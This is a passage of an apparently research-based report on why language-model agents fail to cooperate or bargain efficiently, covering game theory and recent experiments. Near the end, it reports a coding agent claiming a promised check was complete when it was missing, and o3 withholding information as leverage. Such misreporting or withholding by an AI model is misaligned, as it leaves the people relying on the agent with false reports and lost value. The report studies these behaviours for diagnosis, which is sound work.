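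Agents can also settle the dispute by accident. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four older open models in a 50-round game. Matching on Opera gave player A a payoff of 2 and player B a payoff of 1, and matching on Football reversed these payoffs. When the models answered without reasoning, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, whichever model was player A, even though player B had the information that Football was better for it. Opera was also the first option listed, so the models may have favoured whatever came first. If so, a convention unrelated to fairness solved the coordination problem and gave player A twice as much as player B. When copies of the same model reasoned before choosing, player B began to press for Football and some pairs coordinated less well.

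Restraint seems harder in an unequal game. Yao and colleagues varied how much two bidding agents valued a shared resource. The agents behaved alike and kept their bids low when the values were close, but abruptly switched to selfish bidding when the gap was large. A focal point can help two sides divide a surplus if both recognise it. Aharon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B did well for both sides in a one-round bargaining game, partly because it avoided claiming items that the other player also claimed.

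Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, varied the agents' objectives. One copy of Gemma 3 12B represented autonomous vehicles, another represented human-driven vehicles, and the two bargained over shares of a road. They had up to five rounds and reached agreement when their claims added up to no more than the whole road. They agreed in 32 percent of trials when both were told to get as much as possible, and in 99 percent when both were told to be fair. When only one was told to be fair, they agreed in 84 percent of trials if that agent represented the autonomous vehicles and 55 percent if it represented the human-driven ones.

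When the two kinds of vehicle were equally numerous, the aggressive agents agreed in only 1 of 15 trials, compared with 35 percent of the others. This does not fit the theory neatly, because an even split should be an obvious focal point when the numbers are equal. The agents may have had too little reason to compromise, since the simulator responded to a failure to agree by dividing the whole road in proportion to traffic, which meant they lost time but no space.

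Instructing agents to be fair did not always produce good agreements either. Pairs of fair agents sometimes claimed so little that part of the road went unused, and only 73 percent of their trials met the researchers' standard for efficient use. The meaning of "fair" also varied. When the fair agent for human drivers received information about traffic safety, it argued that slow human reactions justified a larger share. Agreement was 55 percent with that information and 70 percent without it.

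A companion paper, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), examined how negotiations broke down. Across all conditions, 330 of 1,080 trials ended without agreement. In all of these, at least one agent responded to pressure or dismissal by raising its claim, which happened in only 2.7 percent of trials that reached agreement. This does not show that escalation caused the failures, since agents with incompatible aims would be more likely both to escalate and to fail to agree.

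Equal division can also lead to poor outcomes. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied agents that needed shared resources for different projects. The agents requested identical amounts in 12.5 percent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had poor outcomes because an unequal split would have served the agents better. They had settled on an easy compromise without finding out what each of them needed. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), AI buyers and sellers usually reached a deal, but only 21 percent of Claude's deals and 15 percent of GPT-5.4's were close to the Pareto frontier. Only about 8 percent of each model's deals were both efficient and reasonably even.

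Agents in bargaining games sometimes fail to agree because one makes a poor offer when a better one would have benefited everyone, including itself. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented different groups and voted on a single offer, which needed all three votes. Two of the four available plans benefited everyone. In one game, the groups had a fallback of 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The proposer offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71, the second representative vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. Another plan would have given them 57, 47 and 50.

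The second representative was certain to lose by accepting, so the proposer was not driving a hard bargain that might have succeeded. In 60 games, the groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement only 6 times. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, they reached one 31 times. The voters approved every offer that benefited everyone and vetoed every offer that would have made one group lose points. All the payoffs were public, and showing the proposer this count prevented many of the failures without changing what anyone wanted.

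Language models can also be too accommodating. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), seven agents played a version of the board game Diplomacy in which countries earn points by keeping fewer military units than their territory would support. The paper proves that a simplified version contains a bargaining problem, because two players can both have access to a territory that only one of them can hold, and each prefers the equilibrium in which it holds the territory. In the full game, agents built on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did well as a group by disarming together, but this left them vulnerable to agents designed to exploit them. That is mostly a weakness against defection. Nobody has yet measured how much a language model loses by accepting several principles of fairness when its partner insists on one.

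## Why deals fail when agents hide information or commit to demands

Two agents that accept the same principle of fairness can still fail to make a deal. One reason is that each agent has information about its principal that the other can't check, such as the lowest price the principal would take, and may gain by misstating it. The other reason is that both agents may have committed in advance to demands that add up to more than there is to share.

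### Failed deals and deals that should not happen

Suppose Firm 1 could sell Firm 2 an hour of its time on the cluster. Giving up the hour costs Firm 1 c, and the hour is worth v to Firm 2. If v is higher than c, any price between c and v benefits both firms. The total gain is v − c whatever the price, because every extra unit the buyer pays goes to the seller. With a cost of 60 and a value of 100, a price of 90 splits the full gain of 40 unequally, with 30 going to the seller and 10 to the buyer.

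If v is lower than c, no price would benefit both firms, and walking away is Pareto-optimal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, call this a no-gains-from-trade scenario, and call the case where v is higher than c a gains-from-trade scenario. An agent that always closes a deal does well when there are gains from trade and badly when there are none, so a high agreement rate alone is not evidence of good bargaining. An observer who sees only that the talks ended can't tell which scenario it was, and often the agents can't either, since neither knows both v and c.

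### What private information costs

Suppose both firms think it fair to split the gain equally by setting the price halfway between c and v. Each knows only its own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both reported their numbers honestly, they would trade whenever v was higher than c. This would happen half the time, with an average gain of 1/3 per trade, so the expected gain would be 1/6.

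But a seller can earn more by overstating its cost. Suppose its cost is 0 and the buyer is honest. An honest seller always makes the sale, at an average price of 1/4. A seller that claims a cost of 1/3 loses the sale in the third of cases where the buyer's value is below 1/3, but sells in the rest at an average price of 1/2. This raises its expected profit from 1/4 to 1/3. The buyer has a similar incentive to understate its value.

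Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed a game in which both sides can hide what a good is worth to them. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. The sale fails, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

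The two sides trade in 9/32 of cases, with an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64 (about 0.141). If every worthwhile deal went through, it would be 1/6 (about 0.167). Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, reports that the agents get 84.375 percent of the possible gains. They lose about 44 percent of the worthwhile deals but only about 16 percent of the value, because the deals that fail are those with the least to gain.

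Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other bargaining procedure would achieve a higher expected gain in this case. Their general theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item, each of whom knows only its own valuation. The valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, if three things also hold:

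- Both sides play equilibrium strategies.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, given its own valuation.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

The theorem covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including long conversations between language models. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove this with the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there could be a broker who asks both sides for their valuations and then does what they would have done in that game with those valuations. If a party could gain by lying to this broker, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the game would not have been in equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only need to consider brokers to whom both sides report honestly, and they show that no such broker can meet all the conditions.

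The theorem's result depends on its conditions. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. An outside subsidy would also work, but in the standard case it would have to be at least 1/6, which is as much as the trade is expected to produce. The theorem also fails when the two valuations are correlated, because each side's report then carries information about the other's valuation.

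Less information can help too. Suppose the buyer knows only whether its value is above 1/3, and the seller knows only whether its cost is below 2/3. If they trade at a price of 1/2 whenever both conditions hold, Schottmüller calculates that they get 88.9 percent of the possible gains, more than fully informed parties can. Giving AI agents only rough instructions does not by itself achieve this, because a principal that knows its exact valuation when it writes the instructions has the same reason to misstate it as an agent would.

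For other distributions of cost and value, the loss can be larger. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best feasible procedure always preserves at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee holds in general. Earlier work had shown only that the guarantee was between about 32 and 74 percent.

These figures are the best that any rules can achieve, and agents may do worse. Chatterjee and Samuelson's game has other equilibria, with expected gains anywhere from 9/64 down to zero. In the standard case, private information makes the drop from 1/6 to 9/64 unavoidable, but better play or better rules could prevent any further loss.

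### Incompatible commitments

Bargaining can also fail when nothing is hidden. Suppose the two firms can earn 100 from a joint project, both know this, and both consider an equal split fair. Before the talks, each firm decides whether its agent will be flexible or bound to demand 60. Two flexible agents split the money equally, and a flexible agent facing a demand for 60 accepts the remaining 40. If both agents are bound, they get nothing, because their demands add up to 120.

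| Demand game | Firm 2: flexible | Firm 2: demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Firm 1: demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A firm that knows its rival is bound to 60 does better by staying flexible and taking 40, so the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. The firms rank the table's three agreements differently, which makes this a distributional dispute. Agreeing that 50–50 is fair does not settle the dispute, because a firm still gains 10 by committing first.

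If neither firm can see what the other has done, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 1/5. Both then commit, and the talks break down, in 4 percent of cases, and each firm expects to get 48. Larger demands make breakdown more likely and reduce what each firm can expect. For a demand of D between 50 and 100, each firm commits with probability (D − 50)/50. If the firms can bind their agents to demand 90, each does so 80 percent of the time, the talks break down in 64 percent of cases, and each firm expects only 18.

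*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists incompatible commitments among the reasons why even intelligent agents may fail to cooperate, along with an inability to make credible commitments, different notions of fairness, and false beliefs about the other side. The ability to commit causes the breakdown in the demand game, but in version B of the cluster, agents could escape the dilemma if each could bind itself to respect the usage limit as long as the other did.

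### Why delegation could make commitments more credible

A human negotiator who threatens to reject an offer of 40 can give in at the last minute, and the other side knows it. A principal could instead delegate to an AI agent that can't accept less than 60, show its program to the other side, and leave it to negotiate alone. This makes the threat more believable because nobody in the talks can withdraw it. But it only helps the principal if the other side sees the commitment before making its own and believes that the principal won't secretly intervene. If both principals deploy such agents at the same time, their demands are incompatible and neither gets anything.

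Principals can already do a milder version of this through prompts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models bargain over supply contracts and told the agents how patient each side was. These patience settings accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how the agents divided the gains that the experimental design could explain. A firm that loses money with every day of delay can therefore deploy an agent that bargains as if it could wait.

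An agent makes a threat credible only if it sticks to its instructions. Bergemann and colleagues report that even leading models sometimes accept deals that are worse for them than no deal. In 19.2 percent of negotiations in Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. If stronger models are as reliable at keeping to a demand as they are at refusing such contracts, commitments will become more credible as models improve, and clashes between commitments could become more common.

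### Safe Pareto improvements

Making the outcome less harmful when commitments clash can make clashes more frequent and leave both sides worse off. Suppose the two firms agree that each will get 20 instead of nothing if both demand 60. Committing is now less risky, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each firm commits with probability 1/3 instead of 1/5. Breakdowns rise from 4 to about 11 percent of cases, and each firm's expected payoff falls from 48 to about 46.7.

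The firms could also agree on 50–50 before either commits. But a firm that expects its rival to give way has no reason to sign, because it expects to get 60. Even a firm that doesn't expect this may say it does in order to get better terms.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements* to get around both difficulties. The principals agree beforehand on instructions that make every possible outcome at least as good for both of them as it would have been otherwise, without changing either agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. Because this holds for every outcome, neither principal needs to predict who would have won.

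Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Both players can dare or swerve, and Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede by choice, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces the highest total payoff of any outcome, and an agreement between the players makes use of this. The agents still choose Dare or Swerve, but their choices are now only labels, and the agreement specifies what the players must do for each pair of labels.

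| Agents' choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Player 1's agent chooses Dare and Player 2's chooses Swerve, for example, Player 2 actually concedes and Player 1 pays 3 in return, so their payoffs are 5 and 3. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This change does not affect which of two gambles a player prefers, so each agent has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each dares one time in six in both versions. An agent that would have come out ahead still does, but each player now loses 2 in a clash instead of 9.

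This works only if certain outcomes of the original game leave some value unused. In the demand game, three of the four outcomes already divide the full 100, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorems imply that no safe improvement is possible, even if the firms can pay each other.

They propose another scheme that would work there, in which the firms sell a security to an outsider. In the demand game, it would pay 100 if the agents clashed by both demanding 60, and nothing otherwise. After a clash, the firms would carry out the project anyway and give the 100 to the holder, so the clash would still earn them nothing. With a 4 percent chance of a clash, the security is worth 4. If the firms sell it for that price and split the money, each firm gains 2 whatever happens, and its expected payoff rises from 48 to 50. The buyer must have no influence over the agents, and the firms must not make commitments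 that raise the security's price by making a clash more likely.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build the improvement into the agents. Each principal submits a program that contains its default way of bargaining. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome and both programs allow renegotiation, the programs replace that outcome with one that is better for both principals. The guarantee is relative to the defaults, so a principal could still undo the benefit by writing a tougher default in response.

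Applying these ideas to language models would require agents that play a game the same way when someone changes its labels and rescales its payoffs. Current models may not do this, since those that Aharon and colleagues tested often chose whichever option came first. Several safe improvements may also exist that favour different principals, and choosing among them is a new bargaining problem. In simulations with random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements available more often but tended to make this choice harder.

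### How language models bargain with private information

In Liang and Xu's main experiments, a buyer knew something about demand that the seller did not, and the two negotiated the quantity and the payment. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. The researchers compared the results with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy and updates its beliefs correctly after every offer.

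The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations and got 95.4 percent of the possible gains if delay is ignored. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and under the experiment's discount rates this delay destroyed between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gains. The loss occurs only if waiting makes a deal less valuable, and an extra round between two programs may take only seconds. Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms really lose. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but were more efficient (98.9 percent against 91.0 percent).

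The division of gains depended on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. These differences reflect how the gains were divided, not lost value. Greater capability did not guarantee a larger share. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' models.

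Bergemann and colleagues found that bargaining hard and closing deals conflicted less than one might expect. Five leading models played 15,000 negotiations in which both sides had hidden price limits. The most successful model, which opened far above its cost and then made concessions, had the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate. The most accommodating model had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate when it was the buyer. Five models are too few to show that tough opening offers caused the success.

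Training can make closing deals conflict with winning a larger share of the gains. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller open models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but reduced the share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

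Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tried to find out why agents get less than they could. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, replaces the other negotiator with a simulator whose price limit, urgency and bargaining style are hidden. They ran each of 13 agents through the same 1,800 negotiations, some of which had no mutually beneficial price. They scored those negotiations separately, so an agent couldn't improve its result by agreeing to everything.

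The researchers know how the simulator works, so they can calculate the best possible strategy and divide an agent's shortfall into three parts. They first let the agent negotiate normally, then give it the correct probabilities for the simulator's hidden traits. The resulting improvement measures how much the agent lost through poor *inference*. Next they reveal the traits themselves, and the further improvement measures the loss from *uncertainty*, which even perfect reasoning could not have removed. The remaining gap to the best strategy is a failure of *control*, because the agent had the information but did not use it well.

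In TERMS-Bench, the leading models closed nearly all the deals that could benefit both sides, but they differed in how much they gained, how well they judged the simulator they negotiated with and how reliably they followed the rules. Agents negotiate only over price, so any surplus they miss in a mutually beneficial deal goes to the simulator, and it is lost to both sides only if the deal fails. Most of the surplus these models missed therefore went to the simulator.

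### Agreements that leave value unused

When a contract has several terms, agents can agree on a price and still choose other terms that suit neither of them. In *From Chats to Markets*, few deals came close to the Pareto frontier. The study used AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks, including apartment rentals and food delivery. Its agents bargained over terms such as lease length or delivery speed as well as price. If a tenant would pay 50 extra for a longer lease that costs the landlord only 10, leaving it out loses the pair 40, and no change in the rent can recover that loss.

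Agreement was common, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100 on the overall measure, which also rewards speed. Average scores were 5.7 points lower in markets with more than two participants. Many of these shortfalls, unlike those in TERMS-Bench, involved value that nobody received. The agents did not know each other's priorities, but they could have found better terms by proposing exchanges. Few deals were both efficient and reasonably even, because some left value unclaimed and some of the efficient ones gave one side much more than the other.

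In the driving experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 750 of 1,080 trials ended in agreement. Neither side had a hidden cost or value, and both agents knew how much traffic each group had. Neither had irrevocably committed to its demand, so both could have lowered their demands in the trials that failed.

The simulator's fallback division of the road reduced the value of each share by 10 percent for every round after the first. After five rounds, a share was worth about 66 percent of its full value. The agents could have had the same division at full value in the first round, so by this measure each failure wasted about a third of what was available. As in the supply-chain study, the loss depends on an assumed penalty for delay. The agents also gave a private target for their share along with each public claim. The two numbers were often identical even when the public message was tougher or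 friendlier than the private note, so the agents seem to have bluffed more in their wording than in the shares they claimed.

### A confidential intermediary

If people withhold information because the other side could exploit it, a trusted third party might be able to use that information to benefit both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with pairs of people, not AI agents, who negotiated the sale of a web domain. After a pair agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

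People have more reason to be open once they have a deal to fall back on. While the price is undecided, a buyer with an urgent deadline has to hide it, because the seller could hold out for more. After they agree, the buyer can reveal the deadline without risking the agreed price, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals, so the intermediary almost never moved money from one side to the other. It added terms such as the timing of payment and help with the transfer. Only 12 of the original agreements contained any terms besides the price, while all 75 proposals did. This suggests that the original deals left value unused and that the intermediary recovered some of it. Participants with the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared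 with 4.90 for those without it.

However, Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction rather than actual gains, and they tested only a single fictional sale with small stakes. The comparison group had no interview after the negotiation, so some of the difference may come from the extra attention or from being offered something described as an improvement. People might also bargain differently in the first stage if they came to expect a second.

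The intermediary also worked only on deals that people had already made. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would still apply to a broker that tried to rescue failed sales, because buyers and sellers would have the same reasons to misstate their valuations to it. A broker that sought its own profit could make the loss worse. In the standard case with valuations between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximizing broker allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, so sales take place in 1/8 of cases, compared with 9/32 under the best procedure without a broker.

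## How to tell which cause is at work

A record of what agents did is rarely enough to explain why they failed. Suppose the computing cluster's log shows that Firm 1's agent wrote its data in the first format and Firm 2's agent wrote in the second. The agents may have guessed differently, as in version A, or each may have insisted on the format its own firm preferred, as in version C. Or one of them may have broken an agreement on formats because unreadable data kept a rival from copying its firm's results. Similarly, when an exchange stalls because one agent never answers a request, that agent may not have noticed that its partner was waiting, may profit from keeping the information, or may be holding out for a better price.

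### Three questions, in order

The definitions of the three causes lead to a procedure:

1. **Was there an outcome within reach that every agent preferred to what happened?** If not, this was not a cooperation failure. A buyer who values an hour of computing at 50 and a seller whose cost is 60 are right to walk away.
2. **Would any agent gain by departing from that outcome while the others kept to it?** If this is true of every better outcome, the cause is defection. If at least one better outcome is stable, go on.
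3. **Do the agents rank the stable outcomes differently?** If so, the cause is a distributional dispute. If they agree on the best one, or are indifferent between them, it is a coordination failure.

Applied to the cluster, the questions give these answers:

| | Version A: formats mismatch | Version B: both exceed the limit | Version C: formats mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better outcome for both? | Yes, either match | Yes, both respect the limit | Yes, either match |
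| Does departing from it pay? | No, 1 falls to 0 | Yes, 2 rises to 3 | No, any payoff falls to 0 |
| Different rankings? | No, both are indifferent | Not needed | Yes |
| Cause | Coordination failure | Defection | Distributional dispute |

The order matters because firms can also disagree about outcomes that would never hold. In version B, suppose both agents respect the limit 80 percent of the time and Firm 1's agent alone exceeds it the other 20 percent. Firm 1 would average 2.2 and Firm 2 would average 1.6. Both firms prefer this to both agents exceeding the limit, but Firm 2 would rather have equal restraint. Settling this disagreement would not help, because either agent could still gain by breaking the agreement.

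The procedure can miss one-sided defection. If only Firm 2's agent exceeds the limit, Firm 1 gets 0 and Firm 2 gets 3, and no other outcome in the table is better for both firms. The procedure would then stop at its first question, even though Firm 2's agent has defected. The analyst should therefore also ask what the agents are likely to do next. Once Firm 1's agent exceeds the limit too, both firms get 1.

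The answers also depend on whether the agents will meet again. If there is always an 80 percent chance of another round, two agents that play grim trigger expect 10 points each, compared with 5 if both always exceed the limit, and neither would gain by switching strategies. Failing to adopt grim trigger is therefore a coordination failure, although each round on its own is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that tries grim trigger with a partner that always exceeds the limit expects 4 points instead of 5, so doubt about the partner can stop both from trying it, as in the Stag Hunt.

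Payoffs determine which causes are possible, but not which one operated. In version C, the agents also mismatch if each generously chooses the other firm's favourite, so the analyst has to check what each agent chose before concluding that either insisted on its own firm's favourite.

### Evidence about goals and payoffs

An agent's instructions are the easiest evidence to obtain, but they may not match the rewards in its environment. In the information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Sharing helped them do this but left the sender's own revenue unchanged. The instructions alone would therefore suggest that every agent would share, but the payment rules alone give no basis for predicting what any agent would do.

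An analyst can also reconstruct payoffs from the task. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each matching one of six two-player games. Two people who read 30 of these without payoff numbers chose the same game for 26. But every scenario stated the outcome of each pair of choices. The original risk descriptions were much less specific, and most of those involving strategic interaction fitted several games.

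Writing the payoffs into the prompt removes this ambiguity but can change what the agent does. When Cobben and colleagues added numbers to their Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken scenarios, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points and choices that maximised the total payoff fell by 10.6 points. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, models chose the equilibrium action in the Prisoner's Dilemma about 91 percent of the time. A model may therefore defect in a simplified laboratory version of an incident even if it would not have defected in the original task.

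### Self-play, cross-play and scripted partners

Comparing self-play with cross-play helps to show whether cooperation fails because agents are tempted to defect or because their plans don't match. Copies of one model face the same temptation to defect as separately trained agents do. If agents cooperate with their copies but not with separately trained partners, the more likely explanation is that the partners follow different conventions or principles. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* tested which of the two differed by running cross-play with both matching and clashing welfare functions. Cooperation dropped more sharply when the welfare functions clashed, which pointed to different principles rather than different conventions.

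A drop in cross-play is not conclusive, because it can also occur when a cooperative model meets one that defects. In *GT-HarmBench*, results were 6 points lower in cross-play on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Success in self-play can be misleading too, because copies may match by always choosing the first option listed. Pairs matched in 85 percent of the benchmark's pure coordination scenarios when these included payoffs, but shuffling the options lowered the rate by 10.5 points. Failure in self-play is also ambiguous, since copies may be tempted to defect or may have no way to take different roles.

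A scripted partner removes some of this uncertainty, because the researcher knows what it will do. If an agent keeps defecting after it has had time to see that its partner always cooperates, it is probably not acting out of mistrust. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, with both scripted partners and other models. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner had defected. The corresponding rates for GPT-5 Nano were 2.1 and 1.0 percent. Against a partner that kept defecting, the two models would look almost the same, but Claude's defections were mostly retaliation and GPT-5 Nano's were not.

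The last round of a game with a known length is another test, because the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 percent of games through round nine and in none in round ten, which is strong evidence of temptation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round. It may have placed some value on cooperation itself, or it may not have accounted for the game ending, and Affonso's design cannot separate these explanations. The nine leading models in the study played only scripted partners, with one trial for each combination, so their average cooperation rates also depend on which scripts they played against.

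### Changing one thing at a time

If the analyst can run the situation again, the most informative test is to change one feature and leave everything else alone. Theory predicts different results for the three versions of the cluster:

| Change | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent announces its choice first | The other matches it | Both still exceed the limit | The other may match it or hold out |
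| Breaking an agreed plan costs more than 1 | No effect | Both can keep to the limit | The firms still disagree about the plan |
| A coin that both can see selects the plan | The agents match | Both still exceed the limit | The agents match if both accept the odds |

If a message between the agents ends the failure, they probably lacked information about each other's plans. A failure that continues does not prove that they were tempted to defect, because they may have used the message badly. In Khatua and colleagues' study of coding agents, for example, messages reduced conflicting edits without raising the success rate.

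A penalty used to test for defection has to apply to breaking an agreement, not to choosing a particular option. A penalty for choosing the second format would also solve version A, because it would give both agents a reason to choose the first. An analyst who saw the failure disappear might then wrongly conclude that an agent had been defecting.

The coin solves both versions A and C, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. Comparing it with a fixed recommendation that always names the first format can help. In version A, the agents should follow whichever they are given. In version C, if Firm 2's agent accepts the coin but refuses the fixed recommendation, it is objecting to the division. If it accepts both, the agents may only have needed a common cue, although it could also have accepted a poor share because it expected no better.

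Yadav and colleagues used the same approach to separate unwillingness from lack of skill. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86 percent of the best possible result when it only had to answer requests, but 26 percent when the system answered requests for it and it had to ask for information and submit tasks. Its main problem was therefore lack of skill, whereas they found that o3's was unwillingness. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71 and 76 percent in the same two conditions, which suggests that it had some of both problems.

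How an agent responds to a remedy is weaker evidence. GPT-5-mini's results resembled o3's, at 19 percent when it only had to answer requests and 95 percent when the system answered for it. Paying it $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the reward for a task, raised its output by 75 percent. But explicit instructions, which should mainly help agents that lack skill, raised its output by 99 percent. Those instructions covered when to ask, send and submit, so they changed several things at once.

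### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

A language model's stated reasons are not enough to diagnose the cause of a failure. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private notes, which the agents wrote before acting, for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage. They found such phrases in 39.3 percent of o3's notes and 0.1 percent of o3-mini's, yet the two models did about equally badly when they only had to answer requests. The absence of hostile language was therefore a poor guide to whether a model would be a useful partner.

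The notes that do contain such language are also ambiguous. In one, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could keep what it needed. The rules let a sender keep its own copy, so o3 may have misunderstood them. Yadav and colleagues think the notes confirm that the withholding was deliberate, but they acknowledge that the reasons a model writes may justify a choice without having caused it.

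Treating an explanation as a hypothesis to test makes it more useful. If an agent withholds information because it thinks sharing means losing its own copy, reminding it that it keeps the copy should lead it to share. If it still withholds the information, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

### Chicken

Chicken is hard to classify because it combines a temptation to defect with a dispute over who gets more. In the demand game described earlier, two firms divide 100, and each can be flexible or commit to demanding 60. If both commit, they get nothing. Both would do better with a 50–50, 60–40 or 40–60 split. The even split is unstable because either firm would gain 10 by committing. The uneven splits are stable because the firm with 40 would get nothing if it also committed, and the firm with 60 would get only 50 if it became flexible. The firms rank the two uneven splits in opposite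 orders, so the procedure classifies the breakdown as a distributional dispute.

That answer is correct but leaves out the temptation that makes the even split unstable. Testing one change at a time would reveal both parts of the problem. A penalty of more than 10 for committing would make flexibility the better choice whatever the other firm did. Tossing a coin to decide which firm could demand 60 would also prevent a breakdown. Each firm would average 50, and neither would gain by ignoring the result. An analyst who finds that both remedies work should record both parts in the diagnosis.

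A scripted partner that is always aggressive helps tell Chicken apart from a Prisoner's Dilemma, because giving way to such a partner benefits an agent only in Chicken.

Reassurance encourages cooperation in the Stag Hunt, where a hunter who is sure of its partner should join the hunt, but discourages it in Chicken, where a driver who is sure that the other will swerve should go straight. In *GT-HarmBench*, both sides cooperated in 77 percent of Chicken scenarios, compared with 47 percent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues attribute the difference to the disastrous payoffs when both sides refuse to yield in Chicken. They then tested non-binding messages and contracts with six models. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, and mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts.

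Without messages, the risk of a crash was apparently enough to restrain most models, so those results did not show this temptation. The researchers described the messages and contracts in the prompt, and the models recommended an action for someone else, so the figures may not carry over to agents that exchange messages and act for themselves.

### Broken promises and agents with other goals

Some failures have none of the three causes, and the three questions can lead to the wrong diagnosis. One example is the coding agent that promised to add a check and reported it complete although the check was missing. This is better diagnosed as a lack of skill or a failure to follow instructions, because the agents had already settled on a plan and one of them did not carry it out. Elimination would lead to a diagnosis of coordination failure, since both agents preferred working code, neither gained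 by spoiling it, and they had no dispute about the result.

Before attributing a broken promise to coordination failure, the analyst should check whether the agent gained by breaking it. In Khatua and colleagues' experiment, each agent could take at most 100 actions, so an agent that skipped promised work might have saved actions for its own feature. The researchers saw no improvement when they raised the limit, which counts against this explanation. In a system that rewarded agents for finishing early, the same broken promise could be defection.

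An agent's goals may also differ from its principal's. The analyst should then go through the questions twice, once with the principals' payoffs and once with the payoffs the agents seem to pursue. Suppose the firms in version A do not care which format they use, but training has made Firm 1's agent strongly prefer the first and Firm 2's agent prefer the second. The agents then have a distributional dispute that their principals do not share. Negotiating a fair compromise between the formats would waste effort, because the firms could tell both agents which one to use.

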